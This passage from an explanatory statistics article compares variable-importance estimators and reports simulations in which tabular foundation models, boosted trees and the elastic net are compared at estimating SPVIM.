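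Williamson and Feng's complete estimator had an error of 0.64 in the first experiment and 0.24 in the second, compared with 0.25 and 0.15 for SHAFF. But Bénard and colleagues drew only 500 sets for each method, while Williamson and Feng's simulation used $2n$ draws, which would be 6,000 in the first experiment and 20,000 in the second. Most of the error in the first experiment probably came from which sets the estimator drew, since refitting with SHAFF's choice of sets reduced it from 0.64 to 0.23. Williamson and Feng's estimator performed well in a third experiment with six variables, where 500 draws cover almost all of the 64 possible sets.

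### Does the choice of learner matter?

In November 2026, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen compared six learners, with SPVIM as one of their targets. Two were *tabular foundation models*, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2. These pretrained models predict outcomes in a new dataset by using its labeled rows as context, without further training. The others were three boosted-tree programs and the elastic net, a linear method.

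In their SPVIM simulations, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen gave each dataset ten normally distributed variables. Two correlated variables affected the outcome through their average, a third affected it separately, a fourth was a proxy for the third, and the other six were useless. They varied the sample size, the correlations and the shape of the relationship, and generated 50 datasets for each combination. They estimated SPVIM by computing conditional SAGE values for each fitted model.

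The foundation models and boosted trees performed about equally well. With a nonlinear outcome, the average rank correlation with the true SPVIMs was 0.80 for TabPFN-3, 0.81 for TabICLv2 and between 0.79 and 0.82 for the boosted trees. These differences are no larger than the typical simulation error of about 0.03.

The correlations also understate how well the learners ordered the variables. They cover only the four useful variables, two of which have exactly equal SPVIMs. Because estimates almost never tie, even a learner that ordered everything else perfectly would reach a correlation of only 0.95.

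The foundation models had a clearer advantage in estimating how much each variable predicts on its own. With the nonlinear outcome, they identified 94% and 91% of the important variables, compared with 77% to 85% for the boosted trees. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen caution that their procedure may explain part of this gap, because they tuned the boosted trees on all the variables and reused those settings for models with only one variable.

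The elastic net was the main exception to the similar results for SPVIM. When the outcome depended only on an interaction, the elastic net identified 36% of the variables with positive SPVIMs, about as many as picking at random would. The foundation models and two of the boosted-tree programs identified 92% to 96%. All the learners benefited from a SAGE calculation that used the true conditional distribution of the variables, which analysts of real data don't have.
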